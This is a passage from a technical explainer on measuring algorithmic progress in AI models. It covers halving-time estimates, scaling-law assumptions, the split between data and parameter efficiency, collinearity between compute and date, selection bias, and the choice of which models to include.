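The fixed-score checks changed too. For Megatron-LM's performance, the halving time fell from 14.9 to 11.7 months. The NeurIPS version drops GPT-2 and Gopher and adds ALiBi, with a halving time of 16.6 months. The preferred equation's 6.1 months therefore implies progress two to three times as fast as these direct comparisons suggest. Ho and colleagues are sceptical of the shortest halving times in their intervals.

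Whitfill later found an error in the paper's code, but according to Epoch AI it made little difference to the numbers. Epoch AI now lists the result as 3× a year with an interval from 1.5× to 64×, which corresponds to a doubling time of roughly 2 to 22 months.

### The 22,000-fold gain

The paper's best-known number, a roughly 22,000-fold fall in the compute needed for a given performance, is an extrapolation that assumes the requirement halves every 7.5 months for nine years. Ho and colleagues give this figure for 2014 to 2023, because 2014 is the date of the earliest model in their data with known training compute. Later work often gives the period as 2012 to 2023, perhaps because the whole dataset covers those years. Spread over eleven years instead of nine, the same fall implies a rate of 2.5× a year rather than 3.0×.

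The total is far less certain than a single number suggests, because any error in the halving time compounds:

| Halving time | Gain over nine years |
|---|---|
| 22 months | 30× |
| 8.4 months | 7,400× |
| 7.8 months | 15,000× |
| 7.5 months | 22,000× |
| 6.1 months | 210,000× |
| 2 months | 18 quadrillion× |

The paper's two estimates from its preferred equation, 8.4 and 6.1 months, differ by a factor of almost 30 over this period.

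Ho and colleagues warn that their dataset contains no direct example of a 22,000-fold gain, or even a 10,000-fold one. Observing one would require training an old method with an enormous amount of compute, which nobody had a reason to do. They also say that their work gives no compelling evidence that modern methods would let an extremely small model match a much larger one. The 22,000-fold figure is therefore best read as the fitted yearly rate compounded over nine years. They compare it with a roughly million-fold growth in physical compute over the same period. A separate attribution using Shapley values, which divide credit among several causes, also credited scale with the larger share.

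### What the equation assumes

The equation makes progress exponential at a constant rate. Erdil and Besiroglu chose this form because they had too few models in the early years to estimate each year separately, and they caution that their result is not evidence that the rate was constant. Ho and colleagues tested for a single change in the rate by adding a dummy variable, which is 0 for models published before a chosen year and 1 for later ones. Progress was faster after every cut-off they tried, from 2016 to 2020, but the difference was large only for 2017, the year the transformer appeared. They found no strong evidence of a drastic acceleration, though the test had too little statistical power to rule out a smaller one.

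The equation assumes that efficiency depends only on the date, so every developer has equally good algorithms in a given year. Whitfill notes that, taken literally, this means no AI company could have better algorithms in 2025 than another company or a university group. Epoch AI concedes that the assumption is clearly false. Random differences between developers would mostly add noise, but Whitfill's first rough calculation suggests that selection bias could make the estimated rate about nine times too high.

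The equation also assumes that a gain in efficiency is the same at every scale. The factor e^(g_N·t) multiplies N whether the network has a million parameters or a trillion, so the equation cannot represent an innovation that helps only large models. But *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports experiments in which transformers had a different scaling exponent from LSTMs, an older design that reads text one step at a time, so the gap between their curves widens as compute grows.

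Ho and colleagues tried equations in which the exponents could differ, and concluded that changes in exponents had contributed very little. The evidence for that conclusion became weaker in the NeurIPS version of the paper. The table shows each equation's lowest cross-validation error across the penalties tried.

| Equation | Error, first version | Error, NeurIPS version |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred (version 7) | 0.0486 | 0.0468 |
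| Separate exponents for transformers | 0.0501 | 0.0438 |
| Rising efficiency and changing exponents | 0.0486 | 0.0461 |
| Changing exponents only | 0.0630 | 0.0514 |
| No algorithmic progress | 0.0631 | 0.0629 |
| Compute in place of N and D | 0.720 | 0.0554 |

Leaving out algorithmic progress raises the error by about a third, so the date clearly helps to predict loss. But in the NeurIPS version, the equation with separate exponents for transformers and the one that combines rising efficiency with changing exponents both predict slightly better than the preferred equation. The text still says that the preferred equation outperforms them.

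The test of changing exponents may also have been too weak to detect a change. In the published formula, the exponent varies with the logarithm of the year. If the code used the calendar year itself, that logarithm rose by only about 0.005 between 2012 and 2023. A noticeable change in the exponent would then need a very large coefficient, which the regularisation penalty discourages. The cross-validation results fit this explanation. When only the exponents change, the error is 0.051 without a penalty but about 0.064 with any penalty, which is no better than an equation that assumes no progress.

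The dataset makes changes in exponents hard to detect. About 80% of the models with known training compute used between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOP. Across much of that range, the scaling laws of Kaplan et al. and Hoffmann et al. have similar slopes, even though their exponents are very different.

Finally, the method uses one formula for every kind of network. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the Chinchilla law to transformers, but more than half of the models in Ho and colleagues' data are not transformers. Most of these are recurrent networks such as LSTMs. Fitting the equation to the non-transformers alone gave a central estimate of 8.8 months in the first version, with a 95% interval from −30.6 to 34.8 months, so this fit could not establish that efficiency had improved.

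The form of the equation can change the estimate several-fold. When Ho and colleagues replaced N and D with total compute, the halving time was between 1 and 5 months, or 5× to 4,000× a year. They had good reason to reject this equation, because it treats a network with one parameter and 10²⁴ tokens as equal to one with 10¹² parameters and 10¹² tokens. They also cited its poor predictions. Its error was about 15 times that of the preferred equation in the first version of the paper, but is less than a fifth higher in the NeurIPS version, although they still describe it as far worse than the others. The main reasons to reject it are now its implausible form and results.

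Changes in how researchers measure perplexity are another risk, because the date term will absorb any that happen over time. Ho and colleagues estimate that a year of algorithmic progress lowers perplexity by about 10%. Switching from whole words to fragments of words lowered it by about 30% for one LSTM with an otherwise unchanged design, which would look like more than three years of progress. They expect the switch to appear as a one-time shift around the first GPT models. They consider their results robust to it, since most models tested on the same text had similar vocabularies.

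### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

More recent studies have kept the idea of separating compute from time but replaced perplexity with measures of what models can do. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), Whitfill, Snodin and Becker use the time horizon measured by the research organisation METR. This is the length of task, in terms of how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. They do not fit a full augmented scaling law. They calculate algorithmic progress as a residual:

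growth of algorithms = (growth of time horizon) / ε − (growth of compute)

All growth rates are logarithmic. The elasticity ε is the percentage by which the horizon grows when compute grows by 1% and algorithms stay the same. If ε is 0.5 and the horizon triples in a year, effective compute must have grown ninefold. If physical compute tripled over that year, algorithms account for the remaining factor of 3. With an elasticity of 0.4, the same data would imply a factor of 5.2 from algorithms.

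Using the non-Chinese models with known compute, Epoch AI estimates progress of about 3.5× a year, with an interval from 2× to 40×. It notes that the estimate includes gains from post-training, the further training that follows pretraining, and closely matches the result from WikiText and Penn Treebank. The match only weakly supports either number, because the interval is wide and the two studies cover different periods and measure different things.

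Ho, Denain and colleagues estimate faster rates using their capability scale. Their main estimate is 6× a year, and their estimates for different model families range from 2× to 50×. Switching to an ordinary least-squares regression raises the central estimate more than threefold, to 20×, with an interval from 7× to 40×.

Ho, first author on both the 2024 paper and the benchmark study, wrote in 2026 that his best guess was about 10× a year once post-training is included, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. He added that this guess might change from day to day.

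## Whether progress saves compute or data

An augmented scaling law can have more than one date term, so researchers can also use it to estimate whether better methods save compute or data. This matters when, for example, developers are running out of good text, because a method that lets a model learn more from each page then helps them more than one that makes a network of a given size more capable. The main studies of images and of text reached opposite conclusions, and neither conclusion is firmly established.

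### Where the date term enters

Progress is called parameter-augmenting if the date term multiplies the number of parameters, data-augmenting if it multiplies the amount of training data, and compute-augmenting if it multiplies training compute. The terms come from economics, where a labour-augmenting invention makes each worker count as more than one. Ho and colleagues' formula for language models has date terms for parameters (coefficient a) and data (b), while Erdil and Besiroglu's formula for image classifiers has date terms for compute and images.

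A parameter-augmenting change might let a network of one billion parameters match an older one of two billion trained on the same text. A data-augmenting change might let a network reach the same loss from half the text, because someone removed the junk or because the network learns more from each passage. In vision, a compute-augmenting change might give the same accuracy from the same photographs with half the operations, for instance by needing fewer passes through them.

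Saving data does not always save compute. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained networks makes better use of a fixed body of text, but it multiplies the compute needed for training.

Using a resource more efficiently barely improves performance if that resource is not the bottleneck. Gopher, for example, was too large for the amount of text it was trained on. Under the Chinchilla law, its finite number of parameters adds about 0.05 to its loss, and its finite amount of text adds about 0.22. Doubling its effective parameters would lower the loss by 0.011, while doubling its effective data would lower it by 0.039. Even a method that made parameters infinitely efficient would lower the loss by only about 0.05.

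If a developer has already found the best split between parameters and text, a small percentage gain on either is worth the same. The distinction therefore matters most when developers can't rebalance, for example because text is scarce.

### Dividing the credit with Shapley values

Both papers convert their coefficients into shares of credit with Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it. Because the factors interact, the credit each one gets would otherwise depend on the order in which the researcher adds them.

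Suppose a model has an error rate of 40%. More compute alone would lower it to 30%, better algorithms alone would lower it to 32%, and both together would lower it to 20%. If compute is added first, it gets credit for 10 points (40 to 30), and algorithms get the other 10 (30 to 20). If algorithms are added first, they get 8 points (40 to 32), and compute gets 12 (32 to 20). The Shapley value averages each factor's credit over all possible orders, which gives compute 11 points and algorithms 9. The separate gains of 10 and 8 points add up to 18, and the Shapley value equally splits the remaining 2 points, which require both factors. With three factors, the average covers six orders, and with four it covers 24.

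The shares always add up to the whole improvement, but any error in the fitted formula carries over into them. Nobody trained the models for the intermediate steps, so the two papers' equivalents of the 30% and 32% are predictions from that formula.

The division of credit also depends on which two models the researcher compares. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), a newer study of 809 language models described in MIT FutureTech's *3 Questions* (2026), divides the credit among compute, progress shared by the whole field and the advantages of individual companies. Shared progress contributes the same amount, 0.7 in log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers), to two very different comparisons. From Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5, scale alone explains more than the entire improvement. From Google's Flan-UL2 to Nvidia's Minitron 4B, training compute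 fell about fifty-fold while performance hardly changed, because shared progress and company advantages made up for the reduction in roughly equal parts.

### Image classifiers: mostly compute

Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that algorithmic progress multiplies effective compute by 2.7× a year (95% confidence interval 1.3× to 8.6×) and effective data by 1.5× (0.6× to 3.8×). As logarithmic rates, these are 101% a year for compute (25% to 215%) and 38% for data (−47% to 134%). The interval for data includes 1×, so algorithmic progress may not have increased effective data at all.

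The table shows how they divide the credit for three improvements. ViT-e is a large vision transformer, much newer than the other two networks.

| Improvement | Compute-augmenting progress | Data-augmenting progress | More compute | More images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to ResNet-50 | 59.7% | 5.2% | 35.1% | none added |
| AlexNet to ViT-e | 36.0% | 5.6% | 43.6% | 14.8% |
| ResNet-50 to ViT-e | 27.7% | 6.4% | 40.9% | 25.0% |

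Across all their comparisons, compute-augmenting advances explain between 4 and 11 times as much of the improvement as data-augmenting advances. This difference is larger than the gap between the growth rates of the two, partly because the number of images was not the main bottleneck. Under the fitted coefficients, doubling AlexNet's effective compute would raise its predicted accuracy by 1.8 percentage points, compared with 0.4 points for doubling its effective number of images.

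The ratio is highest for the early comparisons and lowest for the later ones. It falls because the compute term approaches its ceiling as compute and algorithms improve, so further gains in effective compute improve accuracy less. The formula holds both rates of progress constant, so the decline is not evidence that researchers turned to saving data.

Erdil and Besiroglu repeated the calculation in log-odds instead of percentage points, and no share in the table changed by more than about 2.5 points. The result is therefore robust to how they measure improvement. But both calculations use the same coefficients, so the check does not test whether the coefficients are right.

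### Language models: mostly data

The pattern is reversed in the first version of Ho and colleagues' paper. Here "parameter efficiency" and "data efficiency" are the contributions of parameter-augmenting and data-augmenting progress. The RNN (recurrent neural network) in the table is an early language model.

| Improvement | Parameter efficiency | Data efficiency | More parameters | More data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
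| RNN (2012) to LSTM (2016) | 4.9% | 35.9% | 12.7% | 46.5% |
| RNN (2012) to Gopher (2021) | 2.5% | 19.3% | 48.4% | 29.8% |
| Transformer (2018) to GPT-2 (2019) | 0.6% | 4.3% | 48.7% | 46.3% |
| Transformer (2018) to Gopher (2021) | 1.5% | 11.3% | 56.1% | 31.1% |

Data efficiency is credited with about seven times as much progress as parameter efficiency in each of these rows. The ratio is between 6.6 and 8 in all twelve comparisons in the full table. These comparisons don't independently confirm one another, because they all use the same set of coefficients, in which b (0.036) is nine times a (0.004). If those coefficients are wrong, all twelve comparisons are wrong in the same direction.

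In the NeurIPS version, *a* is −0.001. Ho and colleagues dropped the column for parameter efficiency because its share was almost always 0%, and they describe the remaining shares as illustrative.

The results for images and text contradict each other less than they seem to, because the categories differ. The vision formula separates compute from data, while the language formula separates parameters from data. Since training compute is about 6ND, reducing either parameters or data also reduces compute. A classifier that needs half as many passes through the same photographs uses less compute, so this counts as compute-augmenting progress in the vision formula. The main language analysis ignores repeated passes, so needing fewer of them does not count as progress there.

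### Why neither split is secure

The vision estimate is based on little information about the effect of data. AlexNet, ResNet-50 and ResNeXt-101 all trained on the same number of images, so comparing them cannot show the value of extra images. The fit also has several solutions that are far apart but about equally good. Depending on the equation, between 2% and 5% of Erdil and Besiroglu's bootstrap samples switched to a different solution. Their priors suppress this switching, so the estimated split between compute and data savings depends partly on those priors.

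The intervals for language models are too wide to establish either kind of progress separately. In the first version, Ho and colleagues give a 95% interval of −0.058 to 0.032 for a and −0.002 to 0.080 for b. With the scaling exponents held at their central values, effective parameters could be changing by anywhere from 0.4× to 1.6× a year, and effective data by anywhere from slightly less than 1× to more than 7×. The two coefficients are negatively correlated across the bootstrap samples, so a low value of one tends to be offset by a high value of the other, and the combined rate stays positive.

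Cross-validation does not settle the split either. Ho and colleagues tested some equations in which only data efficiency improves and others in which only parameter efficiency does. In the NeurIPS version, the lowest prediction errors were 0.0467 for data only, 0.0461 for parameters only and 0.0468 for the preferred equation, which allows both. An equation in which one common factor shrinks both penalties had a slightly lower error, 0.0457. In the first version, the data-only equation did slightly better than the parameter-only one (0.0487 against 0.0492). All of these equations predict far better than one without any progress, so the results are strong evidence that efficiency improved but give little indication of whether the gains were in data or parameter efficiency.

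The estimated split between compute and data savings varies across the published fits. The yearly factors below are calculated from each fit's central coefficients, while the halving times are the reported bootstrap medians, so the factors and halving times do not match exactly.

| Fit | Effective parameters, per year | Effective data, per year | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version, preferred equation | 1.06× | 2.5× | 8.4 months |
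| First version, allowing for similar models from one paper | 1.4× | 1.7× | 8.1 months |
| First version, counting tokens processed | 0.6× | 23× | 3.5 months |
| NeurIPS version, preferred equation | 0.99× | 3.6× | 6.1 months |
| NeurIPS version, allowing for similar models from one paper | 0.65× | 20× | 4.5 months |

In the first version, allowing for similarities between models from the same paper raises the share of growth in effective compute attributed to parameters from 6% to 40%, but barely changes the halving time. In the NeurIPS version, the same adjustment implies that networks of a given size became about a third less effective each year while each token became 20 times more useful. Neither estimate is believable, but together they give a halving time of 4.5 months, which is fast but not absurd.

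Epoch AI reports the same problem with its own estimates. Most of the estimated gain came from data efficiency, but with small changes to the optimisation set-up, most of it sometimes came from parameter efficiency instead. The overall rate was much more stable.

The total is steadier than its two parts because the parameter and data penalties are of similar size in the fitted formula. A year's fall in loss could come from a reduction in either penalty, and the predictions would be almost the same. If the fitting program subtracts 0.01 from a and adds it to b in the first version's preferred equation, the implied growth of effective parameters changes from +6% to −9% a year, and the growth of effective data from 90% to 115%, all as logarithmic rates. Their sum rises only from 96% to 106%, which shortens the halving time from 8.7 to 7.8 months. The errors cancel less well when the two scaling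 exponents are far apart, so the total also moves a lot in the fit where D counts tokens processed.

Differences between models in the ratio of text to parameters do little to help separate the two terms, although the ratios in the dataset span more than five orders of magnitude. The fitted exponents are so small that, at a fixed amount of compute, a 100,000-fold change in the ratio would change the relative size of the two penalties by less than a factor of two.

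Even a precise estimate of b would not show that algorithms had become better at learning from data, because higher-quality text has the same effect in the formula as a more data-efficient algorithm. Ho and colleagues cite an experiment with a 1.3-billion-parameter model in which adding Wikipedia and other high-quality sources, while keeping the total amount of text fixed, lowered perplexity on WikiText from 8.27 to 5.59. At their estimate of a 10% fall in perplexity per year, that drop equals nearly four years of algorithmic progress. They expect the effect to distort only a few models in their dataset.

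Some improvements belong to neither category. Newer models can process longer passages at once, which makes the next token easier to predict. Ho and colleagues roughly estimate that the yearly reduction in loss from longer passages could be 10% to 60% of the reduction from algorithmic progress. Their formula has no term for passage length, so if the newer models in their sample use longer passages, the fit will attribute some of this gain to parameters or data.

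Separating the effect of better text from that of better methods takes an experiment that changes one while holding the other fixed. In small training runs, Patel and Han's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* found that, between 2019 and 2025, newer datasets cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0 and newer model recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7.

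## Separating the effect of time from the effect of compute

Developers have used more compute and better algorithms almost every year, so a model from 2024 usually has both advantages over a model from 2020. An augmented scaling law has to separate the two effects, but quite different splits between them can fit the data about equally well. Statisticians call this problem collinearity. If a regression attributes too much of the improvement to compute, it underestimates the rate of algorithmic progress.

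In the simplest version, a model's performance P depends on its training compute C and its date t, in years:

P = k·ln C + b·t + constant

The return to compute, k, is the gain in performance when ln C rises by 1, which is a 2.7-fold increase in compute. The coefficient b is the yearly gain at a fixed amount of compute. If every developer's compute grew at exactly the same rate, so that ln C rose by g each year, performance would rise by k·g + b a year, and a researcher could estimate only this sum from the data. Adding 0.01 to k and subtracting 0.01·g from b would leave every prediction unchanged.

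A regression can estimate k only because real budgets vary around the trend, and this variation may be small. If the correlation between log compute and date is 0.9, only 19% of the variation in log compute is independent of the date, and the standard error of k is 2.3 times as large as it would be with no correlation. Errors in the compute figures also have a larger effect, because they make up more of the remaining variation. Random errors in these figures bias the estimate of k towards zero, which makes algorithmic progress look faster.

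In *revisiting algorithmic progress*, an online discussion of Erdil and Besiroglu's work on image classifiers, one of the researchers wrote that the analysis would benefit substantially from models trained with unusual amounts of compute or data for their year. Training such models for this purpose is awkward because techniques designed for large models often do worse than older methods when scaled down.

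### The accounting identity

Let a be the rate of algorithmic progress, meaning the yearly growth in ln C that would produce the gain b. Then a = b/k. If performance rises by G a year in total, G = k·g + b, and so

a = G/k − g

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's residual formula for time horizons is one case of this identity. Suppose performance rises by 0.30 a year and compute grows 4× a year, so g = ln 4 ≈ 1.39.

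| Return to compute, k | Growth of effective compute, G/k | Progress rate, a | Reduction in compute per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 3.00 | 1.61 | 5.0× |
| 0.12 | 2.50 | 1.11 | 3.0× |
| 0.15 | 2.00 | 0.61 | 1.8× |

With a return of 0.216, compute growth would explain the entire improvement, leaving no algorithmic progress. Errors in the rate of compute growth affect the estimate less. If compute grew 5× a year instead of 4×, the middle estimate would fall from 3.0× to 2.4×.

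The benchmark study by Ho, Denain and colleagues shows the same sensitivity in real data. To keep algorithmic progress out of the return to compute, they estimated k within families of models that share a training recipe and differ mainly in size. They had enough data for three families, all from Meta. They also fitted a single line through all models with known compute, ignoring the dates. The table gives their results for models at the frontier of capability.

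| Models used to estimate the return | Return to compute, k | Capability gain at fixed compute, per year | Reduction in compute per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20× |
| Average of the three families | 0.168 | 0.30 | 6× |
| Llama | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5× |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4× |
| All models | 0.22 | 0.21 | 2.7× |

All five rows are consistent with capability growing by about 0.6 units and compute growing nearly sixfold each year, so almost the whole range from 2.7× to 20× comes from the choice of k. The last row is probably too low. Ho, Denain and colleagues point out that fitting a line without dates attributes some of the gains from better algorithms to compute, which makes k too high. They are also suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result, but found no strong reason to exclude it.

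Their ordinary least-squares regression, which estimates the effects of compute and date together, gave an estimate of 20× a year. Its date coefficient of 0.37 implies a return to compute of about 0.12, well below the family average. They treat this regression mainly as a check because compute and date are collinear.

### The return to compute from two model families

For METR's time horizons, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker estimate an a of 1.265 (95% interval 0.667 to 3.614), or about 3.5× a year (about 2× to 37×).

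They estimated the return to compute from two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the algorithms and data stay nearly the same while compute varies. They inferred the models' time horizons from benchmark scores, except that they tested the Llama models on METR's tasks, less carefully than in METR's standard evaluations. They then fitted one slope to all 30 data points, with a separate constant for each combination of model family and benchmark. The slope explained 91% of the variation that the constants did not explain.

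The fit flattened at the highest levels of compute. One possible reason is that Meta trained the 8-, 70- and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama on the same text, so the largest had little text for its size. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker therefore replaced each model's compute with the least compute that would reach the same loss under the Chinchilla law. The share of variation explained rose to 95%, and the slope was about 0.454, so doubling compute lengthens the time horizon by 37%.

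METR found that time horizons double every seven months, a growth rate of 1.19 a year in natural logs. Dividing by the return of 0.454 gives 2.62 for the growth of effective compute. Subtracting the published 1.265 for algorithmic progress leaves about 1.35 for physical compute, or 3.9× a year. With a return of 0.40, the same data would give algorithmic progress of 5.0× a year, and with 0.50, 2.8×. Dividing by an uncertain return also explains why the interval extends much further above the estimate than below it.

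Because this method takes the return from outside the main dataset, it does not depend on how budgets vary around their trend. But it assumes that compute affects the mostly proprietary models in METR's data in the same way as it affects two families of open models, and Whitfill, Snodin and Becker advise caution about this. A curve that flattens as compute grows also fitted their data slightly better than a straight line. If the return is lower for the largest models, the identity gives a faster rate of progress than 3.5× a year.

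### Budgets that respond to algorithms

Whitfill's 2025 note raises a different problem, which more data of the same kind would not solve. The equation in Ho and colleagues' 2024 study assumes that efficiency depends only on the date. If some laboratories have better algorithms than others in the same year, the regression can estimate k only by comparing laboratories that differ in both compute and algorithms. Laboratories also choose their budgets after seeing how well their algorithms work, for example in smaller experiments. Compute may therefore be correlated with the quality of the algorithms, which the dataset does not record.

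To make the bias easy to calculate, Whitfill simplifies the scaling law to its data term. He assumes that the network is so large that parameters never limit it and that there is no irreducible loss. Then

ln L = ln B − β·ln D − b·t − β·ε

Here D is the size of the dataset, β is the scaling exponent and b is the yearly fall in log loss at a fixed D. The new term ε measures how much better a laboratory's algorithms are than the average for that date. The true rate of progress is b/β. A researcher who cannot observe ε fits the equation without it and gets estimates β̂ and b̂.

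Let d be the yearly growth of ln D, let S be the variance of ln D after removing its trend, and let c be the covariance between ln D and ε. In a large sample,

β̂ = β·(1 + c/S)

b̂ = b − β·d·c/S

If laboratories with better algorithms also use more data, c is positive. The regression then attributes part of the effect of better algorithms to data, so β̂ is too high. Because datasets grow over time, the regression also attributes some of the improvement over time to data, so b̂ is too low. Both errors lower the estimated rate, b̂/β̂. If c is negative, both errors reverse and raise the estimated rate.

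Whitfill states this result formally as a theorem. The bias in the rate has the opposite sign to c, provided that datasets have grown, more data lowers loss and algorithms have improved. The theorem also requires c to be greater than −S, since otherwise β̂ would be zero or negative.

Whitfill argues that the published rates could be either too low or too high. They would be too low if the companies with the largest datasets also have the best algorithms, which may be the case because skill at handling data tends to go with skill at designing algorithms. They would be too high if companies with better algorithms use less data because they need less. For example, if Anthropic could release the leading model with a modest dataset, while xAI could not match it even with a massive one, Anthropic would have little reason to collect more.

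*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* provides a little evidence for the second argument. Developers whose models were large for their period tended to be less efficient with compute, but the relationship was not statistically significant. Errors in the compute figures could also produce this pattern, because overestimating a model's compute makes the model look both larger and less efficient.

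Whitfill simulated how large the bias could be, using the real dataset sizes and dates from Ho and colleagues' study. He set β to 0.37 and the true rate of progress to 45% a year, which is about half the logarithmic rate Ho and colleagues had found. He generated differences in algorithm quality with various correlations to dataset size and ran 1,000 simulations for each correlation. The rates in the table are his results, while the coefficients are calculated from his equations.

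| Correlation between data and algorithm quality | Estimated exponent, β̂ | Estimated date coefficient, b̂ | Estimated progress per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 93% |
| 0 | 0.37 | 0.17 | 45% |
| +0.5 | 0.46 | 0.08 | 16.5% |

An error of about a quarter in the exponent can double the rate or cut it by nearly two-thirds. Whitfill warns against taking the exact sizes seriously, because they depend on how much algorithm quality varies between laboratories. He assumed a standard deviation of half the average gain since the reference year, but nobody has measured the true value.

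### Is the published rate nine times too high?

Whitfill also compares the exponent β from Ho and colleagues' regression, 0.04, with the value from experiments that hold the algorithm fixed, about 0.37. Since the rate is b/β, replacing 0.04 with 0.37 would divide the estimated rate by about nine. Whitfill calls this very much a first pass and notes that the exponents could differ for many reasons besides selection.

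The factor of nine conflicts with the note's own equations, because it corrects β and leaves b alone. The selection that biases β̂ also biases b̂, and the two errors cancel in the sum

β̂·d + b̂ = β·d + b

This sum is the total yearly fall in log loss, which is directly observable. Correcting the exponent therefore requires correcting the date coefficient too, and the true rate is (β̂·d + b̂)/β − d. This is the same accounting identity as before, with data in place of compute.

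Whitfill's simulation results imply that datasets in the sample grew by about 0.95 a year in logarithmic terms, or 2.6×. With Ho and colleagues' coefficients of 0.040 and 0.036, the sum is 0.074, which gives these results:

| True exponent, β | Date coefficient, b | Progress rate | Reduction in data needed per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.036 | 0.90 | 2.5× |
| 0.05 | 0.026 | 0.53 | 1.7× |
| 0.07 | 0.007 | 0.11 | 1.1× |
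| 0.078 | 0 | 0 | none |
| 0.37 | −0.28 | −0.75 | the amount needed doubles |

An exponent of 0.37 would mean that algorithms had worsened so much that a model needed about twice as much data each year to reach the same loss. This is implausible and contradicts the theorem's assumption that algorithms improved. A simple ninefold correction would be right only if datasets had not grown.

The calculation still implies that a true exponent of only 0.07, just above Ho and colleagues' 95% interval of 0.023 to 0.062, would make the published rate more than eight times too high. The calculation leaves out the parameter term, so its numbers are only illustrative, but they show that a much smaller bias than Whitfill supposed could inflate the rate just as much.

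The gap between 0.04 and 0.37 is also weak evidence of selection, because the two exponents describe different things. In the experiments, β describes how fast the data penalty shrinks, excluding the irreducible loss. Ho and colleagues' preferred equation has no irreducible loss term, so its exponents describe the entire loss, including the part that no amount of data can remove. Under the Chinchilla law with its original constants, 1% more data would shrink the data penalty by 0.285%, but would lower total loss by only about 0.03% for Gopher and about 0.13% for a network of 100 million parameters trained on 100 million tokens.

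Ho and colleagues gave this explanation little weight, because adding an irreducible loss to their equation hardly changed the exponents. That test is not very informative, since their data were not enough to estimate the irreducible loss precisely. They think the range of compute in their sample is a more likely explanation, because different exponents fit almost equally well over that range.

In an essay for Epoch AI, Ho has since called Whitfill's argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of the 2024 paper. He acknowledges that the bias could go in either direction, but he still believes that the compute needed falls several-fold each year, mainly because several methods give similar answers, which he doubts is a coincidence. But most of these methods use models that developers chose to train, so selection could affect their results. His comparison of GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b,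 which used the same amount of compute, avoids part of the problem but still needs an estimate of the return to compute.

### What could separate the two effects

**Fixing the return in advance.** Researchers can first estimate the return to compute from training runs that share one recipe, then subtract the effect of compute from each model's performance and fit a trend to the remainder. This prevents a correlation between compute budgets and algorithm quality from biasing the estimate of k. Ho, Denain and colleagues used this method, as did Whitfill, Snodin and Becker. Its weakness is that few model families are suitable, and their returns range from 0.12 to 0.20 on the capability scale. The exponent must also describe the same performance measure as the rest of the equation, and the comparison of 0.37 with 0.04 does not guarantee that it does.

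**Laboratory effects.** A regression can give each developer its own constant, so that a company with consistently better methods does not distort the estimated return to compute. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* does this for ten major developers and three groups of smaller ones. It measures performance as the log-odds of a correct answer on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the knowledge test MMLU. A tenfold increase in compute adds 0.789 to the log-odds. At the same compute, the log-odds are 0.692 higher in the last of the paper's three periods than in the first. The efficiency gain common to all developers is therefore 10^(0.692/0.789), or 7.5×. The midpoints of the first and last periods are about 20 months apart, which makes the gain roughly 3.5× a year.

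The details make the agreement with other estimates less impressive. In the regression, the whole gain comes between the first and second periods, and none between the second and third. When only the 122 models from major developers are included, the gain falls to 2.2× and is not statistically distinguishable from no gain. Splitting those models by compute gives a 51-fold gain for the larger half and a 1.7-fold gain for the smaller half, largely because the estimated return to compute is less than half as high among the larger models.

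Constants for each developer also remove only lasting differences between companies. If a company improves its methods and changes its budgets in response, the bias returns. Among models from the major developers, those at the 90th percentile of efficiency still used compute 41 times more effectively than those at the 10th after adjusting for developer and period. The gap between developers was up to 61-fold. Some of the variation within companies will reflect specialised models and errors in the compute figures, but the rest is the kind of unrecorded quality that Whitfill describes.

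An instrument is something that changes how much compute a developer uses but affects performance in no other way. Any performance differences it causes would therefore reflect only the effect of compute. A chip shortage that hit only some developers would reduce their compute, but it would not be a valid instrument if it also led them to work harder on efficiency.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses an instrument for a related question. It estimates how easily AI companies can replace researchers with compute. A company's wages may depend on how productive its researchers are, so the paper uses local wage levels as an instrument for the cost of researchers relative to compute. This does not give a rate of algorithmic progress. Local wages are unlikely to be a valid instrument for the size of a training run, because they also affect how many researchers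 a company hires to improve its algorithms.

In an experiment, the researcher decides how much compute each algorithm gets, so a laboratory's skill cannot influence the budget. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* trains a modern transformer, a transformer without the changes made since 2017, and an LSTM at a range of compute budgets. The researcher can give old methods more compute than their inventors ever used, which breaks the historical link between compute and date. Ho and Whitfill disagree about the 2024 estimate but agree that such experiments are needed. In *the software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), they argue that the existing data and assumptions are shakier than most people realise.

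## Which models to include: the frontier or the whole sample

Until researchers run more such experiments, most estimates of algorithmic progress will come from models that developers chose to publish, and researchers have to decide which of them to include. That choice determines whether an estimate measures how fast the average published model improves, how fast the best model for a given amount of compute improves, or how fast later developers match a past leader with less compute (catch-up). These rates need not be equal.

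The average measures what a typical developer gains by training with the same compute a year later. The best model for a given amount of compute shows what the most skilled developers can achieve, so it suits forecasts of what a leading company will get from its next training run. Catch-up measures how soon someone with 10²⁴ FLOP can reach a capability that first took 10²⁵, which legislators need to know when they write a compute threshold into law.

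*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* gives an average rate and two catch-up figures from the same 809 models. The catch-up figures track the least compute with which a model reached 15% on MMLU-Pro, after correcting for guessing. The yearly rates are calculated from the paper's totals and dates.

| What the number describes | Total gain | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Average efficiency, all developers | 7.5× | about 3.5× |
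| Least compute to reach 15%, major developers | 50× | at least 6× |
| Least compute to reach 15%, all developers | 8,000× | at least 60× |

Adding the smaller developers' models makes the measured fall 160 times larger. Some of these developers may really have found very efficient ways to reach a modest score, but taking the minimum over hundreds of models also selects for the largest errors and the luckiest results.

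### Fitting the average, the records or the upper edge

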